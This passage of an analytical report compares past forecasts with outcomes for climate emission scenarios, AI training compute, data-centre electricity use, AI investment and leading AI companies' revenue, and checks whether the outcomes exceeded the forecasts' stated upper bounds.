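Part of the explanation may be that factories moved. If a steelworks closes in Ohio and another opens in Hebei to supply the same customers, emissions fall in one region and rise in the other, and the world total may hardly change. Modellers who didn't foresee the move would get both regions wrong but the world total about right. Pedersen and colleagues think it hard to say how much of the gap came from such shifts, because the scenarios barely cover trade in anything but energy. Faster economic growth in developing countries is another possible cause. Whatever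 the cause, the IS92 and SRES ranges were too low to give an upper bound for emissions outside the OECD, and the global comparison doesn't show this.

| Set | Compared with | Measure | Period | Result | Above the top? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA90 | All four scenarios | World level | After 2000 | A few per cent above the highest | Yes |
| IS92 | All six scenarios | World level | 1990–2018 | Near the middle | No |
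| SRES | A1FI | World growth | 2000–2004 | Faster than A1FI | Yes |
| SRES | All 40 scenarios | World growth | 2000–2009 | Faster than 35 of 40 | No |
| SRES | Average for each storyline | World level | 2008 | Above every average | Yes |
| SRES | Six illustrative scenarios | World level | 2008 | Above five of six | No |
| SRES | Marker and illustrative scenarios | Growth outside the OECD | 1990–2017 | Faster than in any | Yes |
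| SSP | Scenarios without new climate policy | World growth | 2010–2018 | At the low end | No |

Five of the eight rows concern SRES, and three of those five have "yes" in the last column. All three are accurate and could be cited selectively to show that experts underestimate emissions, but two compare emissions with something other than the top of the scenario set. The third, growth outside the OECD, is a real exceedance, and it received much less attention than the other two.

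### RCP8.5 and its replacement

Researchers outside the IPCC developed the fourth set, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). Each RCP is numbered by the extra heating it would cause by 2100, which is 8.5 watts per square metre for the highest, RCP8.5. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) later added descriptions of how society might develop, and SSP5-8.5 replaced RCP8.5 as the highest scenario.

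RCP8.5 was designed as a high case, close to the 90th percentile of the scenarios then in the literature. Many climate researchers nevertheless used it as "business as usual", as others had done with the more central IS92a. A study that uses RCP8.5 this way presents the damage from an unusually high emissions path as the damage to expect if governments do nothing more.

Pedersen and colleagues recount that in 2013, after more than a decade of fast growth in emissions, some researchers asked whether RCP8.5, the highest RCP scenario, was too low. Seven years later, researchers were debating whether it was far too high. Its defenders could point out that cumulative global emissions from 2005 to 2020 were close to those in the scenario, and that warming roughly follows cumulative emissions. Its critics were more concerned with later decades, when emissions would have to keep rising steeply to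 match the scenario even as alternatives to fossil fuels became cheaper.

Both sides could be right, because very different emissions paths have similar cumulative totals at first. Suppose emissions are 8 billion tonnes of carbon in 2005 and grow by 1.5% a year on one path and 0.5% on another. By the end of 2020, the totals are 143 and 133 billion tonnes, only 8% apart. In 2100, yearly emissions are 33 billion tonnes on the first path and 13 billion on the second. Similarly, in the scenarios that Pedersen and colleagues examined, yearly emissions reach 30 to 35 billion tonnes with fast, fossil-heavy growth and 10 to 14 billion with slow growth and moderate innovation.

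A gap of 8% is also small enough that the choice of data matters. Raupach and colleagues put 2005 emissions at 7.9 billion tonnes from fossil fuels and industry and 1.5 billion from land clearing, and a running total may or may not include land clearing. The close match up to 2020 was therefore weak evidence that emissions would continue to follow RCP8.5. It was a better reason to use RCP8.5 in studies of the next decade or two, when the totals on most paths will still be fairly close together.

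In April 2026, Van Vuuren et al. (2026) described the scenarios that climate modellers will run for the next IPCC report, due in 2028 or 2029 according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*. They wrote that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". One reason they gave, according to Hausfather, Peters and Forster's *On the death of RCP8.5*, was the trend in renewable energy costs. The World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* says that the new top scenario has lower emissions than the top scenarios in earlier sets. Preliminary estimates suggest that even the lowest new scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5 °C.

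Donald Trump responded to the change in May by writing that the "United Nations TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were wrong. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* explains that the scenarios actually come from ScenarioMIP, a project that develops them for the climate models used in IPCC reports. More importantly, RCP8.5 was a high case, not a forecast, and a good upper bound should usually look too high afterwards. The criticism is stronger against studies that used RCP8.5 as business as usual. Pielke, a critic of RCP8.5, notes that the new top scenario, HIGH, is for exploring a world of increased emissions and is not a reference case, which may discourage people from treating it as business as usual.

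The words "have become" are consistent with the view that RCP8.5 was plausible when its developers published it. Renewable energy was more expensive then, and emissions had been growing quickly for a decade.

Emissions are more likely to stay below the lower top of the range if the slower growth since 2013 lasts. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that new climate policies, cheaper renewables and the spread of fracking may have caused the slowdown, and note that, unlike earlier ones, it did not follow a financial crisis in a major region. These are reasons to expect it to continue. But in 2020 they saw no convincing evidence that the world had begun a lasting move away from fossil fuels, and they counted seven alternating periods of faster and slower growth since 1990. The last long fast period began around 1999, as the SRES teams were finishing their work.

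## Has AI training compute exceeded forecast limits?

AI training compute has stayed within the limits that analysts calculated from budgets and chip supplies in 2018 and 2022, mostly because growth slowed long before reaching them. Lower forecasts have a worse record. The largest known training run exceeded the top of a 2022 projection for 2025, and the most expensive run probably exceeded the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024. The compute behind the largest runs nearly tripled every year between 2017 and 2025, and at that speed a forecast that assumes the wrong growth rate can be off by a factor of thousands within eight years.

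### A budget ceiling from 2018

In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012 (later accounts give 3.4). Compute grew more than 300,000-fold over that period, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, would have given a 12-fold increase. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford to sustain this growth.

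The largest experiment at the time was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, and Carey put its computing cost at about $10 million. Compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows tenfold every 0.97 years. Because the price of computation was falling by a factor of ten every 4 to 12 years, he calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend at most $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

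Carey made a small mistake in the calculation by subtracting the yearly fall in prices from the 0.97 years instead of from the yearly growth in compute. Compute was growing by 1.03 powers of ten a year and prices were falling by 0.08 to 0.25, so costs were growing by 0.78 to 0.95 powers of ten a year, or tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years. Correcting the mistake shortens all his periods by 7 or 8%.

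| Limit on one experiment | Growth from $10 million | Carey's period | Corrected period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, $20 billion | 2,000-fold | 3.7–4.6 years | 3.5–4.2 years |
| US government, $200 billion | 20,000-fold | 4.9–6.0 years | 4.5–5.5 years |
| US government, if new chips make compute 1,000 times cheaper | 20,000,000-fold | 8.2–10.2 years | 7.7–9.3 years |

Carey rounded the whole range to "3.5-10 years" and called his figures upper bounds, since the trend could always stop sooner.

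The trend of compute doubling every 3.5 months stopped long before the cost of the largest runs reached Carey's company limit. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the trend had continued from then, the largest run would have reached about 10³¹ FLOP by July 2025. That month xAI released Grok 4, which has the highest public estimate of training compute of any model. Epoch puts it at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 30,000 times below the trend. Over the whole period, compute doubled every eight months on average. GPT-3, in 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so the trend had already broken by then. GPT-3 probably cost around $5 million, thousands of times less than Carey's limit.

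By 2025, training compute was closer to the limit. At AlphaGo Zero's price per operation, $20 billion would have bought 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2018, less than Grok 4 used. With prices falling at Carey's rates, the same money would have bought between 1.2 × 10²⁷ and 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2025, or 2.5 to 36 times Grok 4's total. The limit has held for seven years, but at the lower end of that range, one more large increase in training compute would exceed it.

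Company budgets have already outgrown the annual research budgets from which Carey took his $20 billion figure, but there is no sign yet of a $20 billion training run. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That figure covers all of OpenAI's compute use, including serving users. A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final training runs account for a minority of compute spending even within research and development.

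Carey's footnotes also cite Brockman, who told a House committee in 2018 that OpenAI expected the trend to last another five years on existing hardware technology. Carey thought this bold. Five more years of that growth would have multiplied AlphaGo Zero's compute by about 145,000, to 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the leading company's forecast was too high by a factor of roughly a thousand.

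### Chips, and the slowdown that didn't come

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise using a trend line well below AlphaGo Zero. On their line, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million at Google's cloud prices. The largest model in October 2024 would have cost a larger share of US GDP than a year of the Apollo programme did, and the largest in June 2026 would have cost more than all of US GDP. If the price of compute halved every two years, that last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two to three years.

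They also calculated a ceiling from the supply of chips, estimating that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year and that each lasted three years. If the trend had continued, a single model finished in December 2025 would have needed all of those chips for three years. That is about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly 3,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The number of chips was a rough guess, and probably too high, but with compute doubling every 3.4 months, a tenfold error in the supply moves the date by only about a year.

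The 3.4-month doubling trend in training compute broke, as Lohn and Musser expected. Even their lower line reaches about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in July 2025, a thousand times the compute used to train Grok 4. GPT-3 already used less than a fifth of the compute on the line in 2020, though they write in the same brief that the doubling had continued more or less uninterrupted up to that model.

However, they also concluded from this that a slowdown might already have begun, and they advised policymakers to look for progress more in talent and better algorithms than in larger amounts of compute. The largest run as of January 2022 had used about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4 used over 400 times as much three and a half years later, which is a doubling every 4.8 months, faster than the eight-month average since AlphaGo Zero. Growth therefore sped up after they wrote, but not enough to return to the old trend.

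They imagined a GPT-4 a hundred times bigger than GPT-3, which would need at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million. They doubted that engineers could easily coordinate enough processors for models of that size. Google's Gemini Ultra probably passed that amount of compute by December 2023, less than two years later. A reader who concluded that growth would soon be slow because its current rate couldn't last would have set an upper bound that was far too low.

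### A projection that could only slow down

Later in 2022, Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation with newer data. Its researchers had found that compute doubled about every six months, rather than every 3.5 months, and slower growth takes longer to exhaust a budget. They estimated that the trend could last another 8 to 18 years, giving 75% weight to the 8-year scenario, 20% to one of 12 years, and 5% to the 18-year scenario.

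They then simulated 10,000 paths in which compute starts at its 2022 level and its growth slows gradually from the recent trend to the pace of Moore's law. For the largest model in 2025, the median was 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an interval from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Epoch describes its shaded range as two standard deviations around the median, so about 1 in 40 outcomes should exceed the top. Grok 4's estimated compute is 3.6 times the top of the range.

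Grok 4 is the clearest case in which training compute has passed a stated upper quantile. xAI has not published the model's compute, but Epoch's estimate would have to be more than three times the true value for Grok 4 to fall inside the interval. The projection gives only the year. If it refers to 1 January, six more months of growth would double the top of the interval to 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July, which Grok 4 would still exceed.

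The researchers warned that these were "projections, not predictions", and their method explains why the top was so low. Growth on each path could revert to Moore's law but could never speed up, apart from a little uncertainty about the recent rate. As a result, the bottom of the interval is nearly four times lower than the median, while the top is only 1.7 times higher. The simulation also followed a smooth trend, although the largest model at any moment is often well above it. To estimate a true 97th percentile for the record run, a forecaster would have needed to allow for both faster growth and a run above the trend.

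### What the largest run would cost

The XPT superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, with an upper end of $70 million. The upper end is an upper quantile for the cost, because it comes from the participants' own 95th percentiles. Hadshar calls the published range equivalent to a 90% confidence interval "for the median estimate", which could be misread as the uncertainty about the group's median.

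The XPT forecast for the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 was probably too low. Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, lists $178 million as the first result for its question *Most expensive AI training run by year*, without giving a year for that result. If that figure is about right for the end of 2024, the outcome was five times the XPT median and 2.5 times the upper quantile.

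A factor of 2.5 is not a safe margin, though, because the cost of a run depends heavily on the accounting. Carey calculated that AlphaGo Zero's final run would have cost $35 million at Google's public prices, but only about $3 million at Google's internal cost. The XPT question also covered unreleased models, and its rules let a panel of experts decide the answer if there was no authoritative source. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 38 questions with known outcomes gives no result for it.

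The superforecasters' figures for 2050 are harder to defend. The spending doubling times that Hadshar derived from their 2024 and 2050 forecasts imply a median of about $300 million for the most expensive run by 2050, and an upper quantile of about $1 billion. Grok 4's 2025 training run may already have passed that median. Its compute would have cost $130 million at the price per operation that Cotra expected for 2025, or about $670 million at the lowest hardware price in the XPT superforecasters' range, with the chips running at half their rated speed. The second estimate is more than twice the 2050 median and about two-thirds of the upper quantile.

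Many of the forecasters had estimated current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Teams argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million, that big companies were cutting back, and that a shortage of data would keep language models small. One team cited a post on AI Impacts, the site that published Carey's essay, to argue that spending couldn't keep growing for many more years. If the post was Carey's essay, it was a poor reason for such a low forecast, because his limit for a company was $20 billion, nearly 600 times the superforecasters' median. The trend could have continued for years before reaching that limit.

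Discussion seems to have made the experts' forecasts worse. Their forecasts started far above the superforecasters' and fell, while the superforecasters' rose only slightly.

In 2020, Cotra forecast a $1 billion training run by 2025. She reasoned that this fitted OpenAI's trend and that companies such as Google could afford it. She also thought a run costing at least $20 million was quite likely by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. The known runs from those years cost much less, and on the figures above Grok 4 also cost less than $1 billion. Undisclosed runs may still have matched her expectations, since she expected the largest unreleased runs to be two to eight times bigger than AlphaStar, a large published run. In 2022, after technology shares fell, she said that a $1 billion run by 2025 seemed a little less likely.

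Her 2020 forecast for total compute was surprisingly accurate. She expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so a $1 billion run would have used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4. The forecast came close because she overestimated spending and underestimated computation per dollar, and the two errors offset each other. By 2022 she had raised her figure for computation per dollar almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, mostly by correcting her assumptions about current conditions. The newest chips were two to three times more powerful than the ones she had used as a reference, large companies paid well below the rental price, and developers were using about half of a chip's capacity rather than a third.

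The XPT superforecasters underestimated both spending and computation per dollar. Their median forecasts for the two multiply to about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, but Gemini Ultra's training had probably used twice that a year earlier.

### A false exceedance on Metaculus

Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) covered the same quantity at several dates. One petaFLOP/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. In one version of the listing, Metaculus shows an upper quartile of about 37,000 petaFLOP/s-days and a final result of 321,000. The result appears to have been nearly nine times a value that forecasters gave a one in four chance of being too low.

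The two numbers belong to different dates. Another version of the Metaculus listing pairs the same quartiles (7,700, 17,000 and 37,300) with a result of 13,500, the record as of January 2022. The 321,000 figure, or 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is the result for a later date in the same group.

When matched to the correct results, the early forecasts were slightly too high. The January 2022 result was below the median forecast of 17,000. The February 2023 result was 31,700, compared with a median forecast of about 57,000 and a lower quartile of 27,000. Both results fell between the lower quartile and the median, which is not unusual.

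Forecasts made just before the acceleration seem to have been too low. In a separate Metaculus project from early 2023, the median forecast for 2025 was 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP among professional forecasters and 6.6 × 10²⁵ among the public, according to a second-hand account. Grok 4 used about 17 and 8 times as much compute, respectively. These are large errors in the medians, but without the upper percentiles it is impossible to tell whether the outcome exceeded what the forecasters thought plausible.

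### Limits for 2030

The best-known current limit comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which concludes that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will "likely be feasible" by the end of the decade. Such a run would exceed GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. It would also depend on developers choosing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars, a decision the paper discusses only briefly. The figure resembles a resource ceiling, but the researchers used conservative estimates of supply, so a larger run would not show that they had miscounted. Epoch's figure is about an eighth of what Lohn and Musser's chip supply would have allowed in 2025, because they gave every data-centre chip in the world to a single model.

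The figures below are all for the largest training run by 2030. The last column shows how often compute would have to double, starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, to reach each figure at the end of 2030.

| Source | Kind of figure | FLOP | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Median | 6 × 10²⁷ | 18 months |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Median of simulated paths | 5 × 10²⁸ | 10 months |
| Metaculus | Upper quartile | 1 × 10²⁹ | 9 months |
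| Epoch AI, limits for 2030 | Feasible run | 2 × 10²⁹ | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Upper end of the interval | 3 × 10²⁹ | 7 months |

The Metaculus forecasts closed in March 2025, before Grok 4 appeared. For their median to be right, growth would now have to slow to the pace of Moore's law for more than five years. That could happen, since a trend that needs ever larger budgets has to slow eventually. But in 2022, Lohn and Musser's readers had equally good reasons to expect a slowdown. The feasible run would need compute to keep growing at about its average rate since AlphaGo Zero.

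*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a slightly lower projection. The performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months and their hardware cost every year, and by 2030 the largest could need two million chips costing about $200 billion. This matches Carey's limit for the US government, but the two amounts aren't comparable because Carey's limit was for one experiment and a supercomputer can train many models before its owner replaces it.

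Checking these limits requires estimates of training compute, and none exist for the leading closed models of 2026. Grok 4 still has the highest published figure. A larger run may already have taken place without anyone outside the company knowing, so a bound that appears to hold may have been exceeded, although missing data can't make a bound look exceeded when it wasn't.

OpenAI's electrical capacity, an indirect indicator of its training compute, rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If OpenAI used the same share of its chips for its largest training run each year, for the same number of weeks, that run's compute would also have at least tripled annually. But OpenAI might have used most of the new capacity to serve customers or run many smaller experiments.

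The lack of estimates also affects forecasts that are due soon. Epoch AI expects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 if trends continue, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. Counting them will require a compute estimate for each model. In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, RAND Forecasting Initiative asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, which is only twice Grok 4's estimated total. The organisers will settle the question using Epoch's dataset and similar estimates, but a developer could pass the threshold without leaving public evidence.

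## Have data-centre electricity, investment and AI revenue exceeded forecast ranges?

A company's electricity use, spending and revenue are harder to hide than the size of its training runs. Data centres have used much less electricity than the highest forecasts implied, and sometimes less than the central ones. The revenue of three leading AI companies at the end of 2025, however, was almost double the median forecast from a year earlier, and probably above the upper quantiles of a large minority of forecasters. Investment has also grown very quickly, but most forecasts of it are single numbers with no upper bound.

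### Early forecasts of electricity use

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007) estimated that American data centres used 61 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2006, more than twice as much as in 2000. Brown and colleagues projected use in 2011 by multiplying the expected number of servers, disk drives and network ports by the electricity each would need, then adding an allowance for cooling and power equipment. If efficiency kept improving at its recent pace, the total would pass 100 TWh. The full figure was about 107 TWh, since a US Department of Energy fact sheet gives a tenth of the projection as 10.7 TWh. Another scenario extended the growth of 2000–2006 and ended higher. Three others assumed extra efforts to save electricity and ended at about 84, 47 and 33 TWh.

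*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016) estimates that US data centres used 70 TWh in 2014, only 4% more than in 2010. This suggests that they used about 68 TWh in the EPA's forecast year. That is within the range of the EPA's scenarios, but its projection from current trends was more than 50% too high.

One reason was that companies bought fewer servers than expected. Shipments grew by 15% a year from 2000 to 2005, but growth fell to 5% a year over the next five years, partly because of the recession and partly because virtualisation let one machine do the work of several. New servers also stopped drawing more power than old ones. Very large "hyperscale" data centres kept their servers busier and needed less electricity for cooling. Shehabi and colleagues calculated that if efficiency had stayed at its 2010 level, American data centres would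 have needed over 600 TWh more electricity between 2010 and 2020.

In 2016, American data-centre consumption was projected to keep growing slowly and reach 73 TWh in 2020. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Energy demand from AI* projects that it will grow by about 240 TWh, or 130%, between 2024 and 2030, which implies consumption of about 185 TWh in 2024. The 2016 projection stopped at 2020, so the 2024 figure doesn't test it directly, and the two organisations may count differently. Still, extending the 2016 trend to 2024 would have given about 75 TWh, which is far too low, whereas the 2007 forecast extended a period of fast growth and was too high.

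The best-known global overestimate comes from Andrae and Edler (2015), *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, which calculated that communication technology could use 51% of the world's electricity in 2030 in the worst case. That figure includes data centres, phones, televisions, networks and the manufacture of all this equipment. For data centres alone, the scenarios ranged from about 3% to 13% of world electricity, with 2,967 TWh in the middle one, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*.

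Andrae and Edler multiplied expected data traffic by the electricity used per unit of traffic, which they assumed would fall by a fixed percentage every year. The result depends heavily on that percentage. Traffic that grows by 25% a year, roughly their rate for data centres, is 87 times larger after 20 years. If electricity per unit falls by 5% a year, as in their worst case, total consumption grows 31-fold. If it falls by 15% a year, consumption grows only 3.4-fold. They also noted that the network operator Telecom Italia had recently improved by more than 22% a year. If electricity per unit fell by 22% a year, total consumption would drop by 40% over the 20 years.

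In a later update, Andrae expected the industry's electricity use to rise from 200–300 TWh a year to 1,200 or even 3,000 TWh by 2025, according to Climate Home News' *‘Tsunami of data’ could consume one fifth of global electricity by 2025*. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025. If his figures covered only data centres, as the low starting point suggests, even the lower forecast was about two and a half times actual use. If they also covered networks and devices, they can't be checked against the data-centre total. DatacenterDynamics reports that Andrae has since revised his 2015 predictions down, though people still quote the old ones out of context.

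### The IEA's ranges

In January 2024 the IEA forecast that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies would together use between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026, up from 460 TWh in 2022, with a base case just over 800 (quoted in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024*, 2024). The Star's *Electricity demand at data centres seen doubling in three years* (2024) reported that consumption could more than double and add the equivalent of Germany's electricity needs. Only the upper part of the range is more than double the 2022 figure, and the base case is about three-quarters higher, so the headline presented a high case as the forecast.

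The IEA's later figures, about 415 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, cover data centres alone. The apparent fall from 460 TWh in 2022 to 415 TWh in 2024 may be due entirely to leaving out cryptocurrency.

If data-centre electricity use grows by 17% again, as it did in 2025, it will reach about 570 TWh in 2026. Cryptocurrencies would then have to use about 230 TWh for the combined total to reach the base case, and over 480 TWh for it to exceed the top of the range, which is more than data centres and cryptocurrencies used together in 2022. The upper bound will therefore almost certainly hold, and the total will probably fall in the lower half of the range.

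In 2025 the IEA published a new Base Case, in which data centres use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030, and three alternatives, for which it mainly reports 2035 results. The Lift-Off Case assumes faster AI adoption and fewer delays in building data centres, and consumption reaches over 1,700 TWh in 2035. The High Efficiency Case assumes better hardware and software, and consumption is about 970 TWh. The Headwinds Case assumes slower adoption and local bottlenecks, and consumption is about 700 TWh. *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* (Fan, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives the Lift-Off figure for 2030 as more than 1,250 TWh. The IEA states no probability for any of the cases, so they form a scenario envelope.

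A year later, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gave a central projection of 950 TWh for 2030, almost the same as before. The IEA said that growth in 2025 was in line with its projections. It thought that shortages had made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that consumption after 2030 could be higher than it had expected.

The table shows the annual growth that would take consumption from 485 TWh in 2025 to several figures for 2030. Fan and colleagues' survey of projections includes one of almost 8,000 TWh, which they treat as an extreme outlier. They don't name its source, but it is probably Andrae and Edler's worst case.

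| Projection for 2030 | TWh | Yearly growth needed from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, Base Case of 2025 | 945 | 14% |
| IEA, central projection of 2026 | 950 | 14% |
| IEA, Lift-Off Case | 1,250 | 21% |
| Andrae and Edler, middle scenario | 2,967 | 44% |
| Extreme outlier | 8,000 | 75% |

Growth of 17% a year would bring consumption to about 1,060 TWh in 2030, between the Base Case and Lift-Off. This holds only if the fast-growing part of the total stays small. Data centres built for AI increased their consumption by 50% in 2025. Suppose they used 100 TWh that year, the figure Wijnhoven and Paccou estimated for AI in a study that Fan and colleagues describe. Consumption at other data centres must then have grown by about 11%. If both parts kept their 2025 growth rates, the total would reach about 1,400 TWh in 2030, above the Lift-Off figure. The IEA projects a lower total because it expects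 AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption over the five years, which is about 25% a year, or half the 2025 rate.

Whether the range holds depends mainly on that slowdown. It may well happen, given the shortages, but the IEA's method has failed before. It relies heavily on the industry's own projections of server shipments. The EPA's 2007 study also used shipment forecasts, and companies turned out to need fewer servers than projected. This time the forecast could be too high or too low. The IEA estimates that the electricity needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, while newer uses such as video generation can need hundreds or thousands of times more electricity per request than simple text.

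Differences in measurement can also make a forecast look exceeded when it wasn't. Fan and colleagues cite an assessment in which global data-centre consumption rises from 230 TWh in 2023 to between 250 and 370 TWh in 2030. The IEA's figure for 2025 is already far above that range, at 485 TWh. But the assessment starts from little more than half of the IEA's figure for 2024, so most of the gap comes from the different starting points. The assessment also assumed that governments everywhere would adopt efficiency policies, which they haven't.

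Fan and colleagues' own projections for 2050 range from 1,800 to 5,000 TWh. They based their limits on growth on 2010–2017, when efficiency gains kept consumption nearly flat, and 2020–2024, when demand grew faster than efficiency. This keeps the lower end from being too high, as it often is in simple extrapolations. The upper end is less secure because it depends on growth slowing, as it usually does when a sector becomes large. Starting from the IEA's 945 TWh in 2030, consumption would reach 5,000 TWh in 2050 if it grew by about 9% a year, but about 9,100 TWh if it grew by 12% a year, as it did in the five years to 2024.

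### Data-centre capacity

Capacity is the power that data centres can draw at one moment, measured in gigawatts (GW), while consumption is the energy they use over a year. In LEAP's fourth survey, in late 2025, the median expert forecast 92 GW of hyperscale capacity worldwide by the end of 2030, up from 36 GW in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also reports medians of 86 GW for superforecasters and 83 GW for the public. All three forecasts are within the IEA's range of 62 to 108 GW. But the survey used the IEA's definition of a hyperscale data centre, so many panelists had probably seen the IEA's projections, and their agreement is weaker support for the range than independent forecasts would be.

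The 108 GW figure is also too close to the experts' median of 92 GW to serve as their upper quantile. An expert who gave it as a 95th percentile would be claiming only a 5% chance that capacity five years ahead will be more than 17% above the median, even though capacity has to grow two and a half times to reach that median. If the experts' medians are about right, capacity could quite easily exceed the top of the IEA's range.

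### Capital spending

Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* forecasts that this will rise by another 75% in 2026, to over $700 billion. Their spending now exceeds the world's investment in oil and gas production.

Stock-market analysts publish spending forecasts for each of these companies, but usually as a single figure or an average across analysts, without an upper bound. A company's own plan for the coming year is also a weak test, because the company decides how much to spend.

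A ceiling on data-centre investment set by adding up the companies' own cash would have been too low, even with the cash counted correctly, because it would have left out borrowing. According to the IEA, investment has outgrown what companies can pay for from their balance sheets, and they now need large amounts from capital markets. Lenders can also withdraw, so a forecast that includes borrowing has to allow for a sudden fall as well as a higher peak.

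An investment forecast in dollars can be far too low even when a forecast of electricity use made at the same time is about right. Some planned data centres will never open, and companies may pay more for the same equipment when chips or memory are scarce. The IEA barely changed its 2030 projection for data-centre electricity use in a year when it expected investment to jump by 75%.

### Revenue

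*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reported a survey that AI Digest ran from late November 2024 to January 2025. One question asked for the combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers. The median was too low even though half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

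The forecasts may have been too low partly because of the baseline. The survey gave revenue figures that added up to $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's was from August 2024. With end-of-year figures, the total would have been about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple each year. Tripling the corrected baseline gives $19.2 billion, still $11.2 billion less than actual revenue, which grew by a factor of almost 4.8.

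How much of the error came from the old baseline depends on whether respondents noticed its date. The median forecast is 3.4 times the survey's baseline. If respondents treated this as one year's growth, the same multiple on the corrected baseline would have given about $22 billion, and the old baseline explains nearly half of the error in proportional terms. If they allowed for the 16 months from August 2024, they were assuming growth of about 2.5 times a year, which implies $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. In that case the old baseline caused none of the error, and respondents expected much slower growth than occurred.

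Some respondents may also have forecast the total for the calendar year instead of the annualized figure for December. If annualized revenue grew at a steady rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, the three companies earned about $15.4 billion over the year, very close to the median forecast. Epoch AI doubted this explanation. Of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full year. But the other 22 were vague, so misreading could have been more common than those counts suggest.

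Respondents could also give 80% intervals, whose upper end is normally a 90th percentile. Only 57.7% of the 111 valid intervals for revenue contained the outcome. Epoch AI doesn't report how many of the rest were too low or too high, but most were probably too low, because the median forecast was about half the outcome. If all of them were, the outcome exceeded 42% of the upper ends, compared with about 10% for well-calibrated forecasts over many questions.

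These 47 misses all concern a single outcome, so they are closer to one surprise than to 47 separate errors. Across the survey's seven numerical questions, the intervals contained the outcome 77% of the time on average, near the intended 80%, with revenue the lowest. More than half of the revenue intervals still contained the outcome, so more than half of their upper ends were at least $30.4 billion. If the organisers had combined the answers as the XPT did, by taking the median of the upper ends, the outcome would not have exceeded the panel's upper quantile.

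In February 2025, a few weeks later, a smaller group of nine forecasters did slightly better. Their median answer to Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025) was $18.2 billion, with an upper quartile of $26.2 billion and a 4.7% chance of more than $40 billion. The outcome exceeded their upper quartile but stayed below their 95th percentile.

The $30.4 billion also combines different accounting methods. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains that when customers buy access to a model through a cloud company, OpenAI counts only its share of the payment, while Anthropic counts the full price. The survey asked about reported revenue, so this doesn't change how the forecasts scored, but it matters when extending the growth rate to later years, because the combined figure rises whenever customers move from OpenAI to Anthropic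 on a cloud platform, even if they spend no more.

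## Have AI benchmark scores exceeded experts' upper estimates?

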